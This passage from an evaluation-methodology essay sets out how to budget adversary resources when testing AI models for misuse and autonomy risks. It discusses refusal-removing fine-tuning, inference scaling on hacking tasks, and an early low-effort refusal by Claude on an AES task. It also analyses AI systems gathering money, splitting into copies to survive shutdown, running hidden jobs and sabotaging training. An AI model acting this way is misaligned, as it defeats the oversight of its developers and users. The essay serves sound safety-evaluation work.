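The glossary does not specify whether the million includes wages, and the answer changes the computing budget by two-thirds. The three-person group gets almost 50% more GPU-hours than the group of ten, although it is probably weaker.

These rows all assume that the group can use the processors effectively. Suppose instead that only two of the ten know how to fine-tune a large model. Each can design, run and learn from one experiment a week, and each experiment takes 1,000 GPU-hours. In 17 weeks they complete 34 experiments, use 34,000 GPU-hours and spend 102,000 euros, leaving almost half a million euros unspent. Doubling the group's funds or halving the price of computing would not let them complete any more experiments.

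The group could try to hire a third engineer. At triple the wage, four months would cost 120,000 euros and the extra 17 experiments another 51,000, which the group can easily afford. It would have more trouble finding an engineer who will work for criminals, and it would need a member who can judge whether the engineer is any good. For a group limited by skill, like this one, a test with 200,000 GPU-hours would exaggerate the threat. A test by the developer's own best engineers could also exaggerate it, even if they used no more than 34,000 GPU-hours.

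Anthropic's higher threshold describes an actor of this kind, with plenty of money but without one rare expert. If a model can supply the missing expertise, the group can immediately spend money it had no way to use before. Skill is therefore the budget entry to recheck whenever a stronger model appears, including another company's model that could guide the group through fine-tuning the model being evaluated.

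In cyberattacks, the skill limit may already be disappearing. OpenAI's top cyber tier, "critical," includes a model that can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. Failing to rule out an ability is weaker than demonstrating it. Still, a budget that assumes ten experienced professionals would miss the main danger of such a model, which is that a single malicious user with an account might not need the professionals.

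### Adding a margin

The budget describes what an actor could do on the day of the test, but a claim about a released model has to hold for longer, possibly for years if the weights are published. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolding and elicitation techniques keep improving. Google DeepMind warns that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting abilities than it puts into assessing them, and sets its alert thresholds to give a warning before the model reaches the dangerous level. The EU Code requires a safety margin that accounts for missed abilities, later improvements and safeguards that attackers might defeat, but lets the developer decide how large the margin should be.

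A developer can set the size by projecting changes in prices and methods separately. Suppose the claim should hold for a year, the price of computing falls by a quarter in that time, and new techniques get the same result from half the computing power. The 600,000 euros would then buy 267,000 GPU-hours, which would achieve as much as 533,000 do now. The test should therefore use about 533,000 GPU-hours, 2.7 times the original amount. Both rates are made up for this example. A developer should estimate the real ones from recent prices and from how much published methods have improved since its last comparable test.

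Cheaper computing would not help the group with two competent engineers do more, so the margin has to be applied to skill. If a new, free software tool let each engineer manage five experiments a week instead of one, they would complete 170 in the four months, using 170,000 GPU-hours and spending 510,000 euros, which they could already afford. A margin based only on the price of processors would miss this fivefold increase.

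It is better to use realistic figures in the budget and add one visible margin at the end. An assessor who rounds up the money, the staff and their skill, and then adds a margin, will have described a group that doesn't exist. Readers also won't be able to see how much of the caution came from evidence. If the test team cannot match the full budget, it can report the level it reached and limit the claim to actors below that level.

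### The most likely actor or the strongest plausible one

A developer could budget for the kind of person most likely to try, or for the most capable group that plausibly might. Anthropic does both for its novel-weapons threshold. Its definition of the threshold focuses on teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors, but it ties the security needed for the weights of a model at that threshold to the "strongest and most plausible threat actors" outside any credible system of governance.

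Developers have good reasons to plan for the likely actor. A state weapons programme can already recruit specialists, so a model may add little to what it can do. Google DeepMind expects low to medium resourced actors to gain the most help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. There are also more of these actors than state programmes. A developer that tested with a state's budget might find every capable model dangerous, and would then have to restrict all of them or start ignoring the result. Google DeepMind explicitly makes this tradeoff for cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want the weights of a model that greatly assists attacks, but recommends less than the highest level of security because the highest level would hinder innovation and automated defences might limit the damage.

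However, the risk depends on how much the model helps each actor as well as on how many actors there are. Suppose 1,000 poorly funded people make an attempt and the model raises each one's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. That adds 0.1 expected successes. If five well-funded teams each gain five percentage points, they add 0.25, more than the individuals do. But if the model helped the individuals ten times as much, they would add 1.0, more than the teams. An estimate of how much a model helps an amateur build a weapon could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so it's risky to exclude either group based on such a calculation.

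If a developer says that a model "cannot" help to make a weapon, the claim covers every user, and it is false if the model can help even one capable team. A developer that has tested only for novices should limit its claim to novices.

The best argument for testing at the higher level is that elicitation can be copied. A rich group might spend a million euros removing an open-weight model's refusals and training it on rare data, and then post the result online. An undergraduate could then download the modified model without paying for any of that work. Prompts and scaffolding that work on a closed model can spread in the same way, at least until the developer blocks them. Hands-on laboratory skill doesn't spread this way, because each person has to learn it.

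A developer can use different actors for different lines of the same budget. Testers fine-tune the model using as much as the strongest plausible group could spend, then give the result to people with the likely actor's training and equipment and see how far they get. This would be too pessimistic if the strong group kept its work secret, as a state probably would. The developer would then need a separate profile for the state, and could base the likely actor's budget on what that actor could do or download alone.

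The same point weakens one of Google DeepMind's arguments about security. RAND, a US research organisation, classifies attackers by their capacity. Google DeepMind argues that the actors who would gain the most help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are unlikely to be capable of stealing a model at the level of RAND's class OC3, but it gives no budget for that class. The argument works if the thief and the weapon-maker are the same. But a more capable group could steal the weights to sell them or to embarrass the company, and the weapon-maker would then only need to find a copy.

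## Testing what a malicious user's budget buys

After setting a misuse budget, an evaluator needs to spend it on improving the model's performance, or estimate how much that spending would have helped. The money can pay for further training, tools such as a web browser, more attempts at each task, longer attempts, or people to work with the model. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, cites research in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in which such techniques improved models about as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training would have. The gain from each technique depends heavily on the task and on how much of the model's capability the developer has already drawn out.

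### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous other people could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company retrained the larger model to be harmful.

Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary who understands machine learning, has strong training infrastructure, can collect data on the harmful subject, and can spend seven figures in dollars on GPU time, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Even $1 million would buy more computing than the EU Code's ten professionals could afford after paying wages. The team used OpenAI's own expertise in the test, including the company's training software and its most effective internal methods. They don't state how many GPU-hours they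 used.

They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Rewarding answers to unsafe requests cut refusals to almost 0% while preserving the model's general abilities. The team then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data. They trained another for cybersecurity on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking into a practice system.

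The biology version improved on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It did well on long written questions but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, which for biology means meaningful help to novices making known threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

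Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with two other open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one open-weight model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before its retraining. Because the team did not retrain the other models or give them the same tools, the comparison understates how dangerous those models could become and probably exaggerates how much danger gpt-oss added.

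In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. The retrained model didn't try to use its browser in 74% of cases, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Neither training on worked solutions nor having the model choose among several possible next steps added more than four percentage points.

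Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to existing biological capabilities but would not significantly advance the frontier. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The conclusion is mostly about marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds given what people can already get. The team acknowledged that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added little.

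The tests were written questions and computer exercises, so they did not measure what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help. The team had fairly small training datasets and basic tools, and did not try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not train the model specifically for self-improvement, the third risk category OpenAI tracked, because they considered the model far from the threshold and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. Self-improvement is the category closest to an autonomy threat model, so the study supports only a claim about misuse.

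OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the methods and results instead of repeating the fine-tuning, which would have taken too many resources. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This limit excluded recommendations such as collecting better data for three months, which the assumed adversary might well do.

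The adversary also has more time than OpenAI did. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report more than 3 million monthly downloads of the larger gpt-oss model. Anyone with a copy can apply training methods developed after August 2025.

### What 36 dollars of computing bought

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a mostly Princeton-based team tested an adversary with a much smaller budget, 8 hours on a single H100, a processor commonly used for AI. That computing time cost less than 36 dollars, and the million-euro group in the earlier example could afford 25,000 times as much. The team used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct and 36 test tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students.

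The adversary could spend the budget before or during deployment. Before deployment, the team fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks that resembled the target, or had the model redesign the sequence of steps the agent follows. During deployment, the team allowed more attempts or more steps per attempt, or had the model rewrite the prompt after each failure. Improvements made before deployment can help with many later targets, while a rewritten prompt usually helps with just one.

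The agent initially succeeded in 58% of single attempts. Within the 8 GPU-hours, the best method was rewriting the prompt after each failure, which outperformed simply trying again. It raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 81%. Fine-tuning on only 33 successful attempts also improved results on tasks the model had not seen. Training for longer on the same 33 attempts made the model's answers less varied, so retrying helped less.

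The baseline counts single attempts, whereas the improved score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The improved score is a fair measure for an attacker who has a copy of the target program and can start again as often as needed. It would be misleading for an attacker facing a login page that locks after a few failures. An attacker with only one chance has to improve the agent beforehand, which costs more, so a small budget buys less.

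The agent could learn whether an attempt had worked, but the team allowed it no hints from people and no help from a stronger model. This was so that the team could attribute any gain to the model, which could matter if a court or regulator later had to decide what had caused a harm. A real criminal would accept help from anywhere, so the result is a lower bound for misuse. The restriction is more realistic for a system trying to improve itself with computing power it already has.

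Spending 36 dollars achieved more in cybersecurity than OpenAI's far more expensive methods, but the Princeton tasks were easier, the score allowed for retries, and OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively for this kind of work before the experiment began. Evaluators can't tell from the size of a budget how much it will improve a model. The Princeton team advised them to keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped.

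### How scores grow with running time

Evaluators usually measure running time in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and most tests stop an agent after a fixed number. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents many more tokens than usual. Up to AISI's limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million allowed agents to solve about another 8% of the tasks. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

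McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI then tried this in other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), they tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and let the models submit answers repeatedly. For five of the benchmarks, they compared the score at the largest commonly used budget with the score at their own budget limit.

| Benchmark | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Limit in this study (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the limit |
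|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | A minority |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

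The other two benchmarks were AISI's own hacking tests. One was a set of 71 short challenges, on which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other was a long simulated attack called The Last Ones, on which three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

Extra running time seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, where it can't, results with 10 million tokens were hardly better than with 16,000. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a lack of improvement may also come from the set-up, such as poor management of the agent's memory, and that a different set-up might do better.

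A larger token budget also makes a model appear able to handle longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models on short hacking tasks, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

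Larger budgets don't always raise scores, even in cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Giving it many more tokens barely improved its score. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), scores on Cybench rose with spending, but scores on a test of defending a network did not. An agent that hits the limit may have needed more tokens or may have been stuck, and an evaluator has to raise the limit to find out which.

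### One long attempt or many short ones

An adversary can also divide a token budget in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together used the same number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who always uses the same split may therefore underestimate some models.

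These scores count the best of ten answers, which helps only a user who can recognise the best one. Feedback makes a similar difference within a single attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they weren't. The evaluator should give the model only as much feedback as the chosen actor could get. Otherwise, a novice's score will depend on judgement that only an expert has.

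### What a rising score does to an inability claim

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 2% with 25 million tokens per attempt and 5% with 50 million, the largest budget tested. The developer wants to report that the model cannot reach the threshold.

McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the limit with the formula

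(score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

This is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add at the current rate. They treat anything below 1 as weak growth. In the example it is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points. If the trend continued, the model would need about 32 times as many tokens (one and a half tenfold increases) to reach 20%, or about 1.6 billion per attempt. If the cost grew in proportion from AISI's average of 10 dollars, each attempt would cost about 320 dollars, which almost any criminal could afford.

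The trend might not continue, but the test gives no reason to expect it to stop. The developer can truthfully claim that the model solved 5% of the tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. This offers some reassurance about a user who can't afford more tokens than that, but none about the million-euro group. The test also doesn't support an unqualified claim about what the model "cannot" do. AISI similarly describes a score that is still rising as a lower bound on what the model can do.

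A score that has stopped rising is much better evidence, unless it is still zero. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test that ended at 10 million tokens would have shown a flat score of zero for every model, including those that succeeded with larger budgets. The Last Ones also has 32 milestones, which let an evaluator see whether an agent that never finishes gets further as its budget grows.

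McFadyen and colleagues note that scores at small and large budgets show what poorly funded and well-funded users could do, respectively. One set of runs can therefore cover several misuse budgets if the evaluator publishes the whole curve of scores against budget.

### Estimating what a larger budget would buy

Individual runs are cheap, but a thorough test needs many of them. At 10 dollars a run, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 short challenges would cost 3,550 dollars, and a thousand attempts at each would cost 710,000 dollars. A criminal interested in a single target doesn't have to pay for the other 70, so an evaluator can have more money than the criminal and still make fewer attempts at any one task.

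The evaluator can extend the trend in tokens per attempt, as in the example above, or the trend in the number of attempts. For the number of attempts, Wallace and colleagues add a term to the earlier formula to allow for attempts that fail for a shared reason:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*).

Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, and *α* describes how much each new attempt adds. The attempts are independent if *α* is 1, but later attempts increasingly repeat earlier mistakes if it is lower. With *p* at 5% and *α* at 1, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99%. With *α* at 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones, and the chance falls to 40%.

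Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges, though they called the method naive. They thought that so many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching published software for weaknesses on its own machines, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network.

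AISI lists predicting the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones as an open problem. Until someone solves it, an evaluator can reserve part of the money to run a random sample of tasks at the adversary's full budget. If the predictions are wrong for the sample, the evaluator should not trust them for the rest. AISI has also released optstop, a free program that stops testing tasks once their results are precise or stable enough and continues with the uncertain ones. That could save money for the sample.

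If the evaluator cannot afford even a small sample, the claim should cover only budgets up to the largest one tested. The evaluator can report the extrapolated score beside the claim as a forecast, with its assumptions. A forecast that stays below the danger threshold is weak support for an inability claim, because extrapolation would miss a task that suddenly becomes possible at 30 million tokens.

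### Novices in a real laboratory

Giving a model more tokens can't show whether a person could carry out its instructions by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

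Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

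So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks with the models' help. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Their mistake is a reason for caution when predicting laboratory results from a model's scores on written questions.

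The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, all the materials they needed and pay for their time, and those given models used versions without the usual safety filters. A real novice would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, a step the trial left out. But the participants could not study the subject outside the sessions or ask anybody for help, and they had only four hours' training in using AI. About 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. A determined group would probably get more out of the same models, and could use newer ones. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

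The trial therefore supports a claim only about untrained people with mid-2025 models. That claim doesn't extend to computer-based attacks, where an agent can do the work itself. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, written for RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared agents with humans in hacking operations and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

### One researcher and 100,000 dollars

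In work Anthropic published in July 2026, the person supplied much less labour and the model did much more. The target was HAWK, an experimental method for signing digital messages, designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that an international team that included Leiden researchers developed HAWK. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody was using it yet.

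Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a company researcher and Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. Several copies of the model read the published research, tested ideas and exchanged messages. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, but larger versions remained impractical to break.

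The million-euro group could afford this several times over, and the model supplied the specialist knowledge. A misuse budget that limited the group to its own members' expertise would have ruled out the attack.

The 100,000 dollars covered one success, without the researcher's salary or the cost of building the software that ran the agents, so it should not be taken as the general price of breaking a cryptographic method. Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. If an attacker spent 100,000 dollars on each of ten methods and broke one, the cost per success would be a million dollars. Anthropic's later searches produced several more attacks on weakened versions of other methods, but only limited improvements against some targets.

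A second result shows how easily a tester could have missed such an ability. Another Anthropic researcher asked Claude to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first the model treated the problem as impossible and didn't seriously try. After the researcher told it that models need "a good amount of prompting", it rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. It eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, also for about 100,000 dollars. A tester who had accepted the first answer would have recorded that the model couldn't improve the attack, when a few sentences of encouragement were enough to make it try seriously.

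Claude took about a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They could not check it by running it, because even the improved version requires an impossible amount of data. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because it runs from start to finish on a computer.

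## Choosing a budget for a system acting on its own

If an evaluator assumes that a malicious user has a million euros, nothing the model does will change that figure. A system acting alone might start with 10,000 dollars and have 200,000 a year later because it is good at earning, persuading or stealing. Its later budget therefore depends partly on the ability the evaluator is trying to measure.

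An evaluator can accidentally assume how much money the system could raise. One who gives it 200,000 dollars has assumed that it could raise that much, and one who limits it to the 10,000 it starts with has assumed that it couldn't. To avoid both mistakes, the evaluator can fix the starting funds and the time allowed, then estimate how much the system could acquire. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues) includes tests for some of the skills involved.

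Suppose testers estimate that the system could obtain $60,000 on its own. They then give it resources worth that amount and see whether it can produce the harmful result. If the money could also make the system better at acquiring more, for instance by paying for fine-tuning on successful frauds, they need to redo the estimate for the improved system.

The budget should cover at least the time until the system is next assessed. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, so 26 weeks would be a reasonable limit for a system that the company can still switch off. A copy running on somebody else's machines won't stop when the next report comes out, so its budget should cover a longer period, such as a year.

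### Four starting positions

The same model can start with very different resources depending on where it runs.

| Setting | Computing power | Model weights | Money and access | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer's company | The share of the company's cluster that its jobs can use | On the company's servers, perhaps within reach | Code, research data and employees' trust, but often no way to pay outsiders | The developer |
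| In a customer's deployment | The customer's servers, plus whatever runs the model | Usually out of reach, unless the customer runs an open-weight model | Email, files, credentials and perhaps a spending limit | The customer or the developer |
| On hardware run by a thief | The thief's machines | A full copy | Whatever the thief leaves | The thief, or police who find the machines |
| With no authorised resources | A machine it is using without permission | A copy on that machine, or a stolen account with a service that runs the model | Nothing until it acquires something | The machine's owner, a cloud company or the police |

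An agent inside a developer's company may start with far more resources than any criminal. Suppose a leading developer has 100,000 chips, and an agent can start jobs on 1% of them. Those 1,000 chips deliver 200,000 GPU-hours in just over eight days, as much as the million-euro group could afford in four months. The agent can also use the company's training code and ask its engineers for help, which criminals could not easily do.

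The agent can't necessarily use all this for its own purposes. A criminal who rents processors can run anything on them that the cloud company doesn't detect. An agent that starts an unapproved training run may be able to continue it only until an employee checks the list of jobs. The resource table for this setting should therefore include how long each resource would stay available once the agent began to misuse it. The agent may also have a lot of computing power but no money, which would matter if its plan required a laboratory.

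The strongest model may also be the one with the most resources. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was keeping a model for internal use that appeared more powerful than its best released one. Outsiders who test only released models would miss both the stronger model and any additional resources it has. Anthropic's policy requires risk reports to cover any internal model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

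Customers' deployments vary too much to base a budget on an average one. A shop's chatbot may be able to do little more than answer questions, while an agent that maintains a bank's servers may hold dozens of credentials. A developer that sells to both should budget for the better-equipped agent, or restrict its claim to customers who grant less access.

On stolen hardware, a system's starting resources depend on the thief. If the million-euro group stole a model and left it running with the group's remaining 600,000 euros, that sum would be the system's starting money. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also leave it running with money.

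A system can also move between settings. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, treats autonomous operation outside the company and unauthorised persistence inside it as separate routes to harm. Each route needs its own budget. A system that stays inside keeps access to the cluster but has to hide from the cluster's owner. If it leaves, it escapes the company's monitoring but has to find and keep its own machines.

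In every setting, the endowment should include whatever the system can reach, even if nobody meant to provide it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that agents in one of Anthropic's evaluations had internet access by mistake, and that the company noticed only during a later review.

### Growth and survival

A simple model shows how the endowment, the time and the system's abilities combine. Let *g* be the fraction by which the system's holdings grow in a week, after it has paid its running costs. Let *s* be the probability that it gets through the week without somebody shutting it down and taking everything. If both stay constant, a system that starts with *H* dollars will on average hold

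*H* × [*s*(1 + *g*)]^*n*

after *n* weeks. The average grows only if *s*(1 + *g*) is greater than 1. If holdings grow by 5% a week, the system needs a weekly survival probability above about 95.2%.

Here are the results for a system whose funds start at 10,000 dollars and grow by 5% a week for 52 weeks. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any model.

| Weekly survival probability | Average holding after 52 weeks | Chance of surviving all 52 weeks | Holding of a system that survives |
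|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | About 530 dollars | 0.4% | About 126,000 dollars |
| 0.98 | About 44,000 dollars | 35% | About 126,000 dollars |

At a survival probability of 0.90, 99.6% of systems end the year with nothing and 0.4% end it with about 126,000 dollars, for an average of 530 dollars. If causing the harm costs 100,000 dollars, the evaluator needs the 0.4% figure rather than the average. The risk from one such system a year might be acceptable, but if 1,000 people each released one, about four of the systems would probably end the year with enough money.

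None of these systems can pay for the 200,000-dollar training run within the year. If growth were 6% a week instead of 5%, a survivor would hold about 207,000 dollars. A claim that the system could not fund the run would therefore depend on a one-percentage-point difference in *g*, and testers are unlikely to measure growth that precisely. They should run the calculation with the highest values of *g* and *s* that their evidence allows.

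The endowment matters even more when survival is unlikely, because a system that starts with more money has to survive for fewer weeks. In the next table, growth is still 5% a week, but there is no one-year limit.

| Starting money | Weeks needed to reach 200,000 dollars | Chance of surviving that long if *s* = 0.90 | Chance if *s* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 109 | 0.001% | 11% |
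| 10,000 dollars | 62 | 0.15% | 29% |
| 100,000 dollars | 15 | 21% | 74% |

At the lower survival probability, ten times the starting money makes success about 140 times as likely. A careless guess at the starting money can therefore make the estimated chance of success badly wrong, even if the evaluator has studied acquisition carefully.

The model treats the system as one unit, although it might run as many copies. Suppose it divides its 10,000 dollars among 100 copies, each with an independent 90% chance of surviving each week. The average total after a year is still 530 dollars, but the chance that at least one copy survives rises from 0.4% to 34%. Splitting up doesn't help if the copies share a cloud account and one discovery would expose them all. Survivors might also pay to replace lost copies. If they do, and copies fail independently, the population can last indefinitely only if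 *s*(1 + *g*) is above 1.

Growth and survival would not stay constant either. A system might run out of easy work as it expanded, which would lower *g*, and larger payments would attract more attention, which would lower *s*. Crime might raise *g* and lower *s* at the same time. Gains can also come all at once, as the Binance thieves' did after months of preparation, so a weekly growth rate describes steady work or small frauds much better than it does a single large theft. The model also counts only money, so the evaluator still has to check whether the system could obtain other resources, such as a legal identity or access to a laboratory.

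### METR's allowance for computing costs

Published rules cover only parts of such a budget. METR's 2024 protocol for testing autonomy set the minimum computing budget for each attempt at twice what a human would charge for the task. If a job takes an engineer eight hours at $100 an hour, the agent gets at least $1,600 worth of computing power.

METR acknowledged that an agent might be a concern even if it could do the job only at 20 times the human cost. It set the lower figure partly because such an agent could not compete with human workers, which rules out threat models that depend on competing. An agent that spends 1,600 dollars on computing for a job it sells for 800 dollars loses 800 dollars on each sale, so its *g* is negative. The rule therefore leaves some margin for a system that has to support itself by ordinary work.

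It fits other settings less well. An agent that uses its developer's cluster doesn't have to make a profit. A thief's income also has no fixed relation to the labour involved, so an agent could spend far more than a human's wages on one break-in and still make a profit. METR's other reason was that agents generally made poor use of much larger budgets. That no longer holds for hacking tasks, since AISI found in 2026 that agents kept solving more of them as their token budgets grew.

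The protocol also scored the average of several attempts, whereas a misuse test may count the best one. METR reasoned that a system has to do routine tasks reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. If a plan has 24 steps and the agent completes each one 90% of the time, it completes all of them in only 8% of attempts. An agent will do much better if it can safely retry a failed step, but not if the failure gets it detected, so evaluators should work out which steps allow a second try before they choose a scoring method.

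### Replacing a company's researchers

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research, which the company considers crossed if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at costs "within a factor of 5". Like METR's rule, this compares the cost of computing with the cost of human labour. If 500 researchers cost a million dollars each per year, models could cost up to 2.5 billion dollars a year and still meet the condition. Those staffing figures are invented, but any realistic ones would put the limit far above a criminal group's budget.

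The factor of 5 suits this threat model because the company supplies the computing power. A developer might pay several times a researcher's salary for work that it can speed up or copy. But the rule doesn't show that a system could get the same resources for a project of its own, and an autonomy budget should be based on what the system could get for that project. An agent that does half the company's research with approval might be unable to divert even a thousandth of the cluster without somebody noticing.

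The threshold has an alternative condition that doesn't require a budget. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If models' effective computing power would normally grow ninefold in a year, at double the pace it would grow about 81-fold. This condition measures results across the whole company, whatever the models cost to run. But it can give a warning only once the acceleration has begun or the company expects it.

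Evidence on whether AI can replace researchers is hard to interpret. Mowshowitz reports that the internal Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of substituting for its researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. These scores don't show whether more computing would help with the remaining work, or how much would be needed to do it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company kept its rating for this risk at "low", but less confidently, because models had scored so high on its best task-based tests that the tests could no longer separate them.

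METR's external *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the report did not adequately support the company's February 2026 argument that this risk was very low.

### A threshold based on access

Anthropic's threshold for harm by misaligned systems, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions, does not include a sum of money. It covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a system could influence both the training of its successors and the evidence about whether they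 are safe.

The threshold requires only moderate ability, so much depends on the resources and permissions the system is given. A fairly weak model with permission to change training code might meet the threshold, while a stronger one that can only answer questions might not. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the threat model already applied to that system and to some earlier ones.

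A budget for this threshold lists the system's permissions: which code it can change, which training runs it can start, whose approval it needs and which safety results it helps to produce. The evaluator can remove one permission at a time and work out whether the sabotage would still be possible. This also shows the developer which access to withdraw. Anthropic recommends that the industry divide up internal systems so that no model gets too many opportunities for sabotage.

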